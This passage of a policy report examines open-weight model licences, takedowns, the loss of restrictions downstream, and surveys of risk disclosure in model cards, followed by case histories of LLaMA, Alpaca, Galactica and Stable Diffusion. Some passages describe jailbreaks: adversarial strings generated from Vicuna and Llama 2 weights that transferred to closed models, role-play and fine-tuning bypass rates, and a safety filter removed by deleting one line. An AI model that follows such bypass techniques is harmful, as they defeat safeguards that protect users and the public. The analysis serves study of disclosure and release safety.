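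Henderson and Lemley think some terms may still be enforceable against a user who actually accepted them, so a developer's case is strongest when the release is gated. When they wrote in 2025, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms of use. Companies had only threatened to enforce their terms or suspended accounts on hosted services.

### Deterrence and takedown requests

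Licence terms can influence people even if nobody sues. A company may prefer to avoid a dispute it would probably win, because litigation is slow and expensive. Researchers also tend to take licences seriously. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that when a group at Stanford University fine-tuned LLaMA to make Alpaca, a model that follows instructions, the group held back the new weights while it talked to Meta. LLaMA had already leaked, so the group can hardly have done this to keep LLaMA secret.

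According to the same article, conscientious researchers obey such terms while bad actors use the leaked copy. That is a serious weakness if the hazard is a dangerous capability, since the people who most need deterring are the least likely to respect the terms. It matters less for faults such as bias. A biased model does much of its damage when ordinary businesses put it into hiring tools or customer service systems, and those businesses have lawyers and reputations to protect. A research-only licence therefore works better for the faults Meta disclosed in OPT-175B than it would for a hazard such as hacking ability.

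Developers can also ask websites to remove copies. In March 2023 an agent for Meta (2023) sent the code-sharing site GitHub a takedown notice about llama-dl, a repository that helped people download LLaMA. The agent had looked at a sample of other users' copies of the repository and believed that most infringed to the same extent as the original. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

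Meta obtained the takedown without proving that it had a copyright in the weights. US law shields a website from liability for what its users upload if it removes material after a valid notice, so a host has good reason to comply before the copyright question is settled. In its notice, Meta claimed to own the copyright or other exclusive rights in LLaMA and didn't mention the research licence. Someone soon posted on GitHub asking for a draft counterclaim arguing that neural networks trained on public data can't be copyrighted. The takedown affected only one site.

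A licence can also give a host grounds to remove a model. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed two models relating to Xi Jinping, China's leader, in 2022 and 2023. In a public decision, its staff cited a section of the underlying project's licence. Hugging Face said the request came from a rightsholder, but it had initially redacted the record and released more only after press coverage. The case suggests that hosts can use licence terms to justify removals that have little obvious connection with a model's safety.

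Lawmakers have also started to rely on licence terms. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to include a term that obliges recipients to preserve a model's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. If Henderson and Lemley are right about enforcement, recipients have little legal incentive to comply with it.

### How restrictions disappear

Licence terms can deter only people who see them. Jewitt, Li and colleagues studied whether restrictions are carried over when programmers build models into software. They collected records of 1.6 million models and 365,000 datasets on Hugging Face up to April 2025, then searched GitHub for Python files that named any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes. They kept only files with code that ran a model, which left 136,375 repositories using 6,999 models. They then compared each model's licence with the licence of the software that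 used it.

When a model had a permissive licence, 91.9 per cent of links led to software under the same kind of licence. The figure was 6.7 per cent for non-commercial licences and 0.4 per cent for licences written specifically for AI models, which often restrict use. Jewitt and colleagues judged that 35.5 per cent of the 362,424 links they could assess broke the terms of the model's licence.

That last figure depends heavily on which rules define a violation. The rate was 1.1 per cent under an earlier study's rules and 3.2 per cent under the European Commission's. Most of the difference comes from software under a permissive licence that used a model under an AI-specific licence. These cases made up 84.9 per cent of the violations, and without them the rate would fall to about 5 per cent. Jewitt and colleagues count them because AI licences commonly require an application to include the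 original terms, a requirement that older rules for software don't take into account.

Some of these cases may not be breaches. An application's licence normally covers the programmer's own code. If that code fetches the model from Hugging Face when it runs, the model keeps its own licence and the programmer may not have relicensed anything. The study also didn't check whether the applications did anything the licences forbid. It is good evidence that applications' licences leave out the models' restrictions, but it can't show how often people violate them.

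Restrictions also weaken before a model reaches an application. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced licence changes among roughly two million models on Hugging Face and their derivatives. It ranked licences so that derivatives tended to move from earlier ones to later ones. Seven of the first eight were Gemma, Llama or OpenRAIL licences, all of which restrict use. Changes generally ran from these towards permissive and copyleft licences, even though people who adapt a restricted model usually have no right to lift its restrictions.

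People fail to pass on even the licence terms that place no burden on them, so deliberate evasion is probably not the main cause. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8 per cent of models labelled with MIT, Apache or a similar licence lacked the full licence text. Among applications using models that had both the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75 per cent kept the notice. Incomplete licences are less common in ordinary software, where earlier studies found them in about 7 to 15 per cent of packages in three large collections. Hugging Face displays a short licence label for each model, and many people seem to treat the label as the licence.

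The Hugging Face card for one model derived from OPT, labelled as handling Ukrainian text, includes the attribution notice that Meta's licence requires. But it wrongly lists the licence as MIT, a mistake that Hugging Face once made with the 30-billion-parameter OPT. The 11-line card doesn't describe the model's training or tests, and it mentions none of the faults that Zhang and colleagues reported.

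Suppose a programmer who wants a model for a commercial writing tool searches Hugging Face for MIT licences and finds this model. The programmer builds it into the tool and publishes the code under MIT as well. Even if nobody meant to break a rule, the tool's users would see neither the research-only term nor any warning about toxic output. An audit based on labels, like the one by Jewitt and colleagues, would record a permissive model in a permissive application and find nothing wrong. Because of mislabelled models, the study's figures could therefore understate the real loss of restrictions.

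In its later licences, Meta tries to make a model's origin harder to lose track of. The *Llama 2 Community License* (2023) makes the acceptable use policy part of the licence and requires an attribution notice in every copy. The *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* also requires anyone who uses Llama to create or improve another model, and then distributes that model, to begin its name with "Llama". A name is more likely than a separate file to stay with the model, and the next user can tell from it which licence to look for.

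These measures do not ensure that people who receive a copy of the model also receive the hazard disclosure. Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache licence that would replace the copyright notice with the model card and attach the acceptable use policy as an exhibit. Anyone who redistributed the model would have to pass on its warnings as a condition of the licence. But most applications already omit the short notices that existing licences require, so hosting sites would need to help get the longer document to users, for example by making people acknowledge the warnings before they download a derivative.

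## What model cards say about risk, and how often

Most model cards contain no warning, and passing on a card without one protects nobody. Several research groups have measured how often cards on Hugging Face include risk information. Their figures range from about 2 to 75 per cent, mainly because they looked at different models and counted different things.

### How many cards describe a risk

The largest count comes from Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. In July 2024 they collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, where about 60 per cent of models had one. They searched the cards for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar topics, then checked what those sections contained.

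| Cards | Number | Share of all cards |
|---|---|---|
| All cards | 461,181 | 100% |
| Cards with a section about risk | 64,116 | 13.9% |
| Cards whose section describes a risk | 9,668 | 2.1% |
| Different risk texts, each counted once | 2,672 | 0.6% |

The other 54,448 risk sections had no real content. In 52,983 of them, the developer had not filled in the template, leaving only its request for information about risks. Most of the rest referred the reader to another card. So although 14 per cent of cards have a risk section, only about 2 per cent of cards describe a risk.

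Nearly three-quarters of those cards repeated text from another card. Copying can be reasonable for a derivative model, but the copied text can't describe anything that further training changed.

Rao and colleagues also analysed the 32,111 cards on Hugging Face in October 2022. At least 4,179 of those, or 13 per cent, described a risk. By 2024 the number describing a risk had more than doubled, but the total number of cards had grown fourteenfold, so the share had fallen. Rao and colleagues suspect that many newer models are fine-tuned versions of well-known ones and that their developers reuse the original card.

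The search would miss a warning in a separate technical report, which is where Meta put its card for OPT-175B. Rao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to identify the risks, and they checked its results against human readers on only 50 cards, where the two agreed 90 per cent of the time. Most importantly, the count gives an abandoned student project the same weight as a model with millions of downloads.

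In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) studied only the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, using a tool that turns a model's page into a standard, machine-readable record. The tool found technical limitations for 16.7 per cent of the models and a safety-risk assessment for 9.8 per cent. These figures may be too low. The tool found no statement of intended use for any of the models, probably because it failed to extract them, since developers do write such statements.

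In the sample, 49 per cent of models whose pages cited a research paper and named a dataset had recorded limitations, compared with 7 per cent of models whose pages did neither. Researchers are used to listing the limitations of their work, and may carry that habit over to their model cards.

Developers write about training far more often than about limitations. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same 32,111 cards from 2022, found a section on training in 74.3 per cent, on limitations in 17.4 per cent and on evaluation in 15.4 per cent. Evaluation sections tended to give one average for a whole test set, although Mitchell and colleagues had proposed model cards largely to get results broken down by group.

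Limitations sections were more common among the 100 most downloaded models, appearing in 39 per cent of their cards. But 89 per cent of those sections included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not intended for production. Users can learn from such a disclaimer what the developer doesn't want them to do, but may not learn what would go wrong if they did it.

### The most downloaded models

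By 2026 nearly every popular model had a card. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026.

| Item | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Stated licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Permissive licence | 307 | 61.4% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

When a model has a permissive licence and no use policy, the developer can influence how people use it only by explaining its risks in the model card.

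The figure of 75.2 per cent is far higher than 2 per cent, but it comes from Chae and colleagues' search for safety-related keywords, some of which are very broad. It therefore doesn't show that three-quarters of popular models have a candid card. The category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, which had matches for 256 models, includes any word beginning with "capabilit", so praise for a model's reasoning capabilities would count as a match. The information security category includes "availability", and the one for environmental impact includes "ecosystem".

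Even a well-chosen keyword can't measure candour, because "bias" appears in "we found no bias", "we found severe bias" and "we did not test for bias". None of these surveys checked a card's statements against the model's behaviour, which would be worth doing because Chae and colleagues cite earlier research that found a significant gap between the performance developers claimed and what independent users got.

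*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards and found that they often mentioned safety evaluation, bias and limitations but rarely described them in depth. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) describes another review of 100 cards, which found that the cards usually gave technical details but mostly left out safety information. It also notes that most such surveys were done before the EU's AI Act applied, so newer cards may differ.

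Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and the number of safety keywords in its card, even though more people read the cards of popular models. Downloads accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation. The developer was a better predictor, with Meta and Google using many of the keywords and Alibaba's Qwen models few.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, seem to contradict this. Among 66,909 models, they found that the most popular tenth had longer cards, more code examples and more links than the bottom 80 per cent. But they compared popular models with obscure ones, whereas all 500 of Chae and colleagues' models were popular. Nor did any of the 31 features they recorded for each model cover whether the card discussed risk, so the longer cards may simply contain better installation instructions.

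### Risks in the cards and harms in the news

The cards that do describe risks mention some kinds more than others. Rao and colleagues sorted 37,401 mentions of risk into seven categories and did the same with 869 cases from the AI Incident Database, most of which come from news reports.

| Category | Share of risks in model cards | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
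| Failures and technical limits | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |

The biggest gap is in malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15 per cent of the incidents. In one case, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars.

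Rao and colleagues also looked at 967 risks that researchers described in academic and industry frameworks. Malicious use made up 17 per cent of these, much closer to its share of incidents, though these researchers also gave little attention to fraud. They wrote far more than developers about privacy and security (12 per cent) and social, economic and environmental harm (18 per cent). Some of those harms develop slowly and may never appear in a news report, so the researchers weren't necessarily wrong to emphasise them.

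Rao and colleagues say that model cards neglect fraud because it depends on human behaviour. A developer can find bias or a tendency to make mistakes by testing the model alone, but a scam also needs a scammer, a victim and a way for one to reach the other, which the developer's test doesn't include. The same ability can also serve many purposes. One card for a video generator listed the risk "outputs realistic faces", an ability useful to both fraudsters and film-makers. Developers may also be reluctant to say that their model could help with fraud, though the study did not examine their motives.

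The comparison is rough. The incident database covers all kinds of AI, including a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray, and journalists are more likely to report a deepfake scam than a slightly biased hiring tool. The developers' column counts copied text every time it appears, so a few widely copied cards could have a large effect on it. GPT-4o did the sorting and matched human judgement in just over 80 per cent of the cases that Rao and colleagues checked, but sorting errors alone probably don't explain a gap as wide as 4 to 22 per cent.

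Bias is first on the developers' list, but that doesn't mean most cards deal with it, because Rao and colleagues counted only the risks that developers chose to mention. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) compared AI ethics guidelines with earlier surveys and ten model cards, and concluded that developers mostly write about capability and reliability and overlook fairness.

### What a usable disclosure contains

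Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often rely on general disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content". Rao and colleagues found similar disclaimers, including "makes mistakes" and "increases risk to users if used irresponsibly". These statements are true of every language model, so no one can use them to choose between two models or decide what protection to add.

A usable disclosure states what the developer tested, under what conditions, how often the model failed and which uses the failure affects. Here is how a developer might rewrite "may generate harmful content" for one kind of harm, with invented figures:

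> We sent the model 500 requests, in English and one per conversation, to write a message impersonating a bank or a relative to get money. It wrote the message in 25 cases (5 per cent). When we presented the same requests as scenes for a novel, it complied in 140 cases (28 per cent). After we fine-tuned it for an hour to comply with such requests, it did so in 460 cases (92 per cent). We did not test other languages or longer conversations. We advise against offering this model to the public as a writing assistant without a separate filter for fraud.

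Someone building a private tool to summarise contracts can see that this hazard hardly concerns them, while someone planning a public writing assistant learns that the model's refusals are easy to get around and that they will need a filter. Other researchers can repeat the test, compare the result with another model's, and see what the developer left untested.

The number of tests also matters. If a model fails none of 20 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With no failures in 500 tests, the limit falls to 0.6 per cent. Readers cannot tell these cases apart if a card reports only "no failures".

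Some existing disclosures come close to what a reader needs. Meta stated how many prompts it used to test OPT-175B for toxicity and compared the results with those of other models. Rao and colleagues also found cards that named precise conditions, such as poor results on texts longer than 128 tokens, but a reader also needs to know how often the model fails under those conditions.

*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) sets out a similar standard, based on earlier research and design sessions with 16 developers. Under this standard, a report should give risks specific to the model, present them clearly, rank them by priority, relate them to real uses and suggest remedies. The ranking and the remedies are worthwhile additions, but the standard doesn't require failure rates, and without those it is hard to know which risk deserves attention first. The paper's software ranks a risk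 higher if it affects more uses or has already caused a recorded incident, which doesn't show how often the particular model fails.

Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) recommend including risk factors in model cards in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, but they accept that a public document can omit details of security vulnerabilities, especially if auditors can see them. In the example above, the developer could publish the failure rates and withhold the prompts that worked best.

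### The proposed safety card

Chae and colleagues propose a standard form, called a safety card, for open-weight models. It would accompany the licence and the acceptable use policy, and the developer would have to say whether the three are consistent.

Much of the form covers what Chae and colleagues call heritage, the other models that influenced this one. A developer may start from another company's weights, train on text that another model wrote, or use a model instead of people to judge answers. Any of these can pass on behaviors and blind spots, including the way a model refuses requests. The developer would have to name these models and describe what each contributed, even if no weights were copied. The developer would also list the stages of safety training and who provided the feedback.

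In the next part of the form, on observed behaviour, the developer records how the model responded to harmful requests that were direct, paraphrased, presented as role-play, built up over several turns or written as jailbreaks. A sample entry reads "Refuses 95% of direct requests, provides alternative". The developer also records the size of the test set, the date, and whether a person or another model judged the answers.

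One part covers hazards specific to open weights. There, the developer is asked to state whether it tried to remove the safeguards, how much effort that took and which method worked best. Few developers publish this information. Casper and colleagues looked at what ten leading open-weight developers reported about models released in 2025. Six described how they had selected or filtered training data, some in no more than three sentences, but the developers generally did not report tests for tampering.

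The form also has a space for hazards the developer did not test, so readers would no longer have to guess what an omission means. Anyone who releases a derivative model would have to update or replace the card. They could refer to the original card but not copy it word for word. The ban on copying is aimed at the kind of duplication that Rao and colleagues found.

The proposal has weaknesses. Many items are checkboxes, such as one for resisting role-play jailbreaks, and a developer could tick them after only a few tests. The section for benchmark results is optional, because Chae and colleagues consider a model's origins more informative than its scores. Origins can suggest where to look for a fault, but a user deciding whether to deploy the model still needs to know how often it fails.

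Chae and colleagues discuss several objections themselves. Developers have an interest in flattering their own models, and some may engage in safetywashing, disclosing things that look impressive without making anyone safer. Chae and colleagues answer that selective disclosure is harder to sustain when card, policy and licence have to agree, and that outside audits would help. They also cite research showing that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform consumers, but reply that the readers of a safety card are mostly developers, who are better able to use it.

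That reply deals with readers, but the surveys suggest that getting developers to fill in the cards is a bigger problem. Developers left more than 50,000 risk sections blank in a much shorter template. A form with dozens of fields may suit a large company, but a hobbyist who has fine-tuned a model over a weekend will probably ignore it.

Software could help developers write model cards. In 2022 few cards had a section on environmental impact, but Liang and colleagues found that model-building tools had written about 85 per cent of the sections that existed. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) introduced a tool that prompts developers to improve their documentation as they work. RiskRAG drafts the risk report itself, using the cards of similar models and records of past incidents.

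In a trial on popular models, the version of RiskRAG that its developers chose recovered about 75 per cent of the risks in the original cards, but only about 20 per cent of the risks it retrieved matched anything in those cards. Some of the rest may be real risks that the model developers left out. When Rao and colleagues checked ten popular models by hand, most of the suggestions seemed relevant. Still, a risk inferred from a similar model is a reason to run a test, and a card that presents it as a finding would be misleading.

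### Whether cards change what people do

Liang and colleagues tested how model cards affect downloads. They chose 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one, and a Hugging Face employee wrote a detailed card for each. The cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each to write. The team uploaded them in two batches in November 2022. They compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the upload with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left unchanged.

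In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2 per cent after cards were added, against 2.4 per cent in the comparison group, so the cards had no visible effect. Liang and colleagues point out that Thanksgiving fell in the period after this upload and may have hidden an increase. In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 10.6 to 47.5 per cent), while the comparison group showed no significant change. With so few models, the difference between the batches could also be due to chance.

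Even if the increase is real, it is weak evidence of any effect on safety. The new cards also explained what the models did, and that alone could have attracted users. The study did not record whether anyone read the limitations, chose a different model or added a filter. The result does offer developers some reassurance, since there is no sign that fuller documentation, including limitations, drove users away.

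The best later evidence on decisions comes from the final experiment in Rao and colleagues' *RiskRAG*. In it, 38 AI developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two similar models for a job, such as subtitling broadcasts. They then read about a real incident connected with that job and risk information about both models, and could change their choice. Everyone did this twice with different pairs of models, once with the risk sections of the original cards and once with reports from RiskRAG.

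After reading the ordinary cards, 76 per cent of developers and 62 per cent of designers changed their choice. After reading the RiskRAG reports, 82 per cent of developers and 70 per cent of designers did. Both groups gave better explanations of their choices after reading the RiskRAG reports. Developers and media professionals became less confident in their decisions whichever document they read, which may be a good sign if they had been too confident before.

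These results do not show that the cards themselves changed so many minds. Everyone read about an incident before choosing again, and no group read about the incident without a risk report. Reading about a speech-recognition model inventing violent language might have been enough to make people reconsider. Rao and colleagues also picked models of similar quality, so people gave up little by switching, and neither choice was clearly safer. The cards they selected had unusually full risk sections, so the results may not apply to the typical card.

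*Interactive Model Cards* (2022) reports a smaller gain from letting people explore a model's behaviour within the card. Although participants better understood the model and its implications for their work, the study concluded that documentation can prompt ethical thinking but cannot replace it.

None of these experiments tracked how people went on to use a model in practice. Chae and colleagues suggest comparing misuse rates over time between models with more and less complete documentation, and running controlled experiments on the developers who build on them. Misuse rates would be difficult to compare for open-weight models, because nobody can observe most of what people do with their copies.

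## What followed the research releases of 2022 and 2023

Between July 2022 and March 2023, developers released BLOOM, Stable Diffusion, Galactica, LLaMA and Alpaca, and admitted faults in all five. The cases can be compared by what each developer admitted, how it restricted access, how long the restriction held, what benefits and harms people have documented, and whether the harms were the ones disclosed. The record for LLaMA is by far the most complete.

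### LLaMA's release and its stated faults

On 24 February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. As with OPT-175B, Meta decided on each application for access, but this time researchers had to apply for every model size. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company chose a non-commercial research licence to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

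*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes fairly small models trained on an unusually large amount of text, up to 1.4 trillion tokens, so that they would be cheap to run. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth of its parameters, and it ran on a single data-centre chip. This removed much of the hardware barrier that had kept researchers from using OPT-175B, but it also meant that a stolen copy would be useful to people without a data centre.

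The tests for harmful output were similar to those for OPT. Touvron and colleagues measured toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, using all of the roughly 100,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. The smallest model averaged 0.106 and the largest 0.128. When they added an instruction to be polite and respectful, the three smaller models became less toxic, but the largest model's score rose to 0.141.

On CrowS-Pairs, the test of stereotyped sentences, the largest model scored 66.6, slightly better than GPT-3 and OPT-175B. Its score for religion was 79.0, about ten points worse than OPT's. Another test used sentences such as "The nurse notified the patient that his shift would be ending in an hour" and asked whom the pronoun referred to. With male pronouns, the largest model was right 72.1 per cent of the time, but 63.3 per cent when the pronoun referred to someone in a job held mostly by women. On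 questions designed to attract false answers, it was truthful 57 per cent of the time, against 28 per cent for GPT-3.

Most of these results covered all four sizes, which was an improvement on OPT. Meta's *LLaMA Model Card* also advised against building applications on the models without further work on their risks, because Meta had not trained them with human feedback. It listed misinformation among the possible misuses. But neither the paper's tests nor the card dealt with fraud, spam or malicious software. Touvron and colleagues called their tests "not sufficient to fully understand the risks".

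### The leak

Access to the weights stayed restricted for seven days. On Friday 3 March, a link to them appeared on the forum 4chan, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The link led to a torrent, a download that users' computers supply to one another, so there was no central copy to delete. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page.

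Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy as balancing responsibility and openness. Meta also began asking websites to remove copies. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, shared one such notice from GitHub and warned users not to upload the weights. The larger takedown of 403 GitHub repositories followed later in March, but none of these measures could remove the weights from the torrent.

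Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a US research organisation, told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the public but open to any malicious person who looked for it. He slightly overstated the contrast, since plenty of harmless people used the torrent too. But he was right to see a problem, because even after access restrictions fail, the developer still loses research by people who respect the licence.

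### What people built on LLaMA

Eight days after the leak, the programmer Simon Willison ran the smallest LLaMA on a laptop. He used llama.cpp, a program by Georgi Gerganov that stores each weight less precisely to save space. The compressed model took up only 4 gigabytes (Willison, 2023). Other people ran it, very slowly, on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison compared the episode to August 2022, when people could first generate images on their own machines and alter the software.

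Researchers also fine-tuned LLaMA to make other models, including Vicuna. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers used the weights of Vicuna and of Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, to automatically generate strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests despite its safeguards. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, whose weights the researchers did not have.

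This result is hard to classify as a benefit or a harm, because companies learned about a weakness in their own models and attackers got a method for exploiting it. The work depended on having model weights. Nothing Meta had disclosed about toxicity or stereotypes would have helped anyone find the strings.

### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading Democrat and Republican on a subcommittee for privacy and technology, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They accepted that researchers with a full model can find and fix more faults, but complained that Meta should have expected the leak and had apparently made no meaningful assessment of what would follow (U.S. Senate, 2023).

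They pointed out that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which someone's son begs for money to get out of trouble, while LLaMA wrote it. They also called Meta's documentation sparse compared with OpenAI's for GPT-4, and said Meta appeared not to have considered the ethics of a public release. That last criticism is partly fair. Meta's model card has a section on ethics, but it covers what the models might write and not what would happen if the weights leaked.

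The senators had little evidence of actual misuse. They cited people using LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and wrong and troubling answers from Stanford's Alpaca, an academic demonstration. They wrote that it was "easy to imagine" LLaMA being adopted for spam and cybercrime. The letter is therefore stronger evidence that Meta prepared badly than that the leak had done much damage by June.

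They asked Meta nine sets of questions, including how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering access through an API or on its own computers instead. These were sensible questions, because either arrangement would have let Meta keep the weights. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat but restated the company's commitment to open science. Some experts told the publication that the letter threatened open-source AI.

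### From research terms to Llama 2

Six weeks after the letter, on 18 July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 for commercial as well as research use. The main commercial exception concerned very large competitors, because companies with at least 700 million monthly users had to ask for a separate licence (Robison, 2023, *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*). Seger and colleagues note that the terms also barred people from using the model's output to train other large language models.

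In February, Meta had presented restricted terms as protection against misuse. In July, Meta (2023) argued that wide access was safer, because a large community could test the models and find problems quickly. The July announcement doesn't mention the leak, so it isn't evidence of whether the leak caused the change. Commercial interest is at least as likely an explanation. Meta said it had received more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA, but not how many it had approved. Llama 2 drew over 150,000 download requests in about a week, according to Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023).

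Meta hired outside testers to attack the chat versions, published an account of known problems, and attached an acceptable use policy. But it also released the pretrained versions, which had not gone through the same safety training. The model became easier to get, and users could choose a less protected version.

### Alpaca

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford University project, showed how cheaply someone could turn LLaMA into a chatbot. The team started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, then had an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, produce 52,000 more examples in the same style for under $500. They fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on these examples in three hours, for under $100. In a blind comparison judged by the five student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and the OpenAI model 89.

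The Alpaca team released its training recipe, data and a public demo on 13 March 2023, but withheld the weights while it consulted Meta. It restricted Alpaca to academic research because of LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's ban on using its models' output to build competitors, and Alpaca's lack of adequate safety measures. The team admitted that Alpaca invented facts even more readily than the OpenAI model, in one example naming the wrong capital of Tanzania, and could produce toxic language, stereotypes and well-written misinformation.

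Taori and colleagues knew that publishing the recipe would help people with bad intentions build similar models, but they expected it to help defenders too. They argued that releasing the weights would add little further risk because the recipe was so simple. This reasoning about marginal risk is weak when developers apply it to their own work, because once they have published the first piece, each remaining piece looks nearly harmless.

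The demo had a content filter, and its output carried a hidden statistical mark so that others could identify the text. The team closed the demo on 21 March, after eight days, citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the demo lasted less than a week, which doesn't fit the dates.

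Closing the demo had little effect on who could make such a model. By early April, GitHub users had copied the code more than 2,400 times to make their own versions. One spin-off, Alpaca-LoRA, could run on a $55 Raspberry Pi. Anyone with LLaMA's weights could follow the same method, including people who had downloaded them from the torrent.

### Galactica

Four months before Alpaca, Meta had also withdrawn a demo but left the more permanent part of the release in place. Galactica was a 120-billion-parameter model trained on some 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other documents, which Meta presented as a tool for summarising research and solving equations. According to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), it went public on 15 November 2022 and Meta paused the demo on 17 November. News reports generally describe the demo as lasting three days.

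Meta had plainly disclosed the model's main fault. According to Analytics India Magazine, every result in the demo carried a notice that output might be unreliable and that language models are "prone to hallucinate text", meaning to invent it. *Galactica* (2022), the paper on the model, also acknowledged that the model favoured popular papers when suggesting citations and would probably need additions before anyone used it in a product.

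Scientists then found this fault in Galactica. Vice reported that it wrote confident summaries of research that didn't exist and attributed invented papers to real authors. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, said its answers to his questions were wrong or biased but "sounded right and authoritative". Users also found that it returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS", probably because of filters Meta had added as a safeguard.

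The warning failed here because the tool was meant to save people the time of reading scientific papers by summarizing them. Checking every sentence and citation would leave little time saved, and the warning doesn't help anyone who skips the checking. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that people could no longer "have some fun by casually misusing it".

Accounts differ on who could still get the weights. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reported that only researchers who asked could have them. But the change history of the model's Hugging Face page (Hugging Face, 2022) shows a standard non-commercial licence and instructions from Meta for loading the full model with a few lines of code, without applying for access. *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* (Snoswell and Burgess, 2022) also reported that the code was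 still available to anyone after the demo closed. On 18 November, Hugging Face staff disabled the box that let visitors try the model on the page.

Meta thus shut down only the version it could monitor. That was defensible if the worry was casual users mistaking nonsense for science, since few of them would set up a model of that size. It would not have stopped someone who wanted to produce fake papers in bulk. The Decoder later observed that the flood of AI fakes some critics had feared did not yet seem to have arrived. Within two weeks, on 30 November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave people another way to generate invented citations.

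### Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion, an image generator backed by the company Stability AI, has the most serious record of harm among these releases. Stability AI offered the weights to researchers on 10 August 2022 and to everyone on 22 August. Solaiman records that the weights leaked before the planned research stage ended.

In the model card for the first public version, the developers stated that the training images came from LAION-5B, a huge collection of links to pictures on the web, and that the collection contained adult material. They said the model was unfit for use in products without further safety measures and that it treated white and Western culture as the default. They also listed misuses, including impersonating people without their consent and showing sexual content to people who had not agreed to see it. They described the model as intended for research only, although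 its OpenRAIL licence allowed commercial use.

People soon used Stable Diffusion to make pornographic fakes of real people. The senators wrote in their letter to Meta that people had also used it to make violent images, and that the pornographic fakes feature women 96 per cent of the time. The second claim misreads their source. The headline they cite gives 96 per cent as the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic, and it dates from 2019, before Stable Diffusion existed.

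The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, provided better evidence in October 2023. Its analysts examined about 11,000 AI-generated images from one dark-web forum and judged nearly 3,000 illegal under UK law. Offenders discussed using openly available image models, including Stable Diffusion, on their own computers.

Two months later, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding links to more than 3,000 suspected images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION, the group behind the dataset, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in 2024, but that could not change models people had already downloaded. The suspected images were a tiny part of the billions in the dataset, and the finding doesn't prove that the model learned to make abuse images from them.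 A model may be able to make such images by combining what it learned separately about children and adult pornography.

The developers had therefore disclosed adult material in the data and the risks of impersonation and unwanted sexual content, but missed the worst part of the data. Their safeguard was also weak. Seger and colleagues note that users could remove the safety filter by deleting one line of code, because it was a separate check on finished images.

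Many people also used the weights in harmless and useful ways. Willison credits outside developers with rapid improvements that, in his view, put Stable Diffusion ahead of its closed rivals. One example is ControlNet, a tool for guiding the composition of a picture, which required access to the weights, as the misuse did.

### BLOOM

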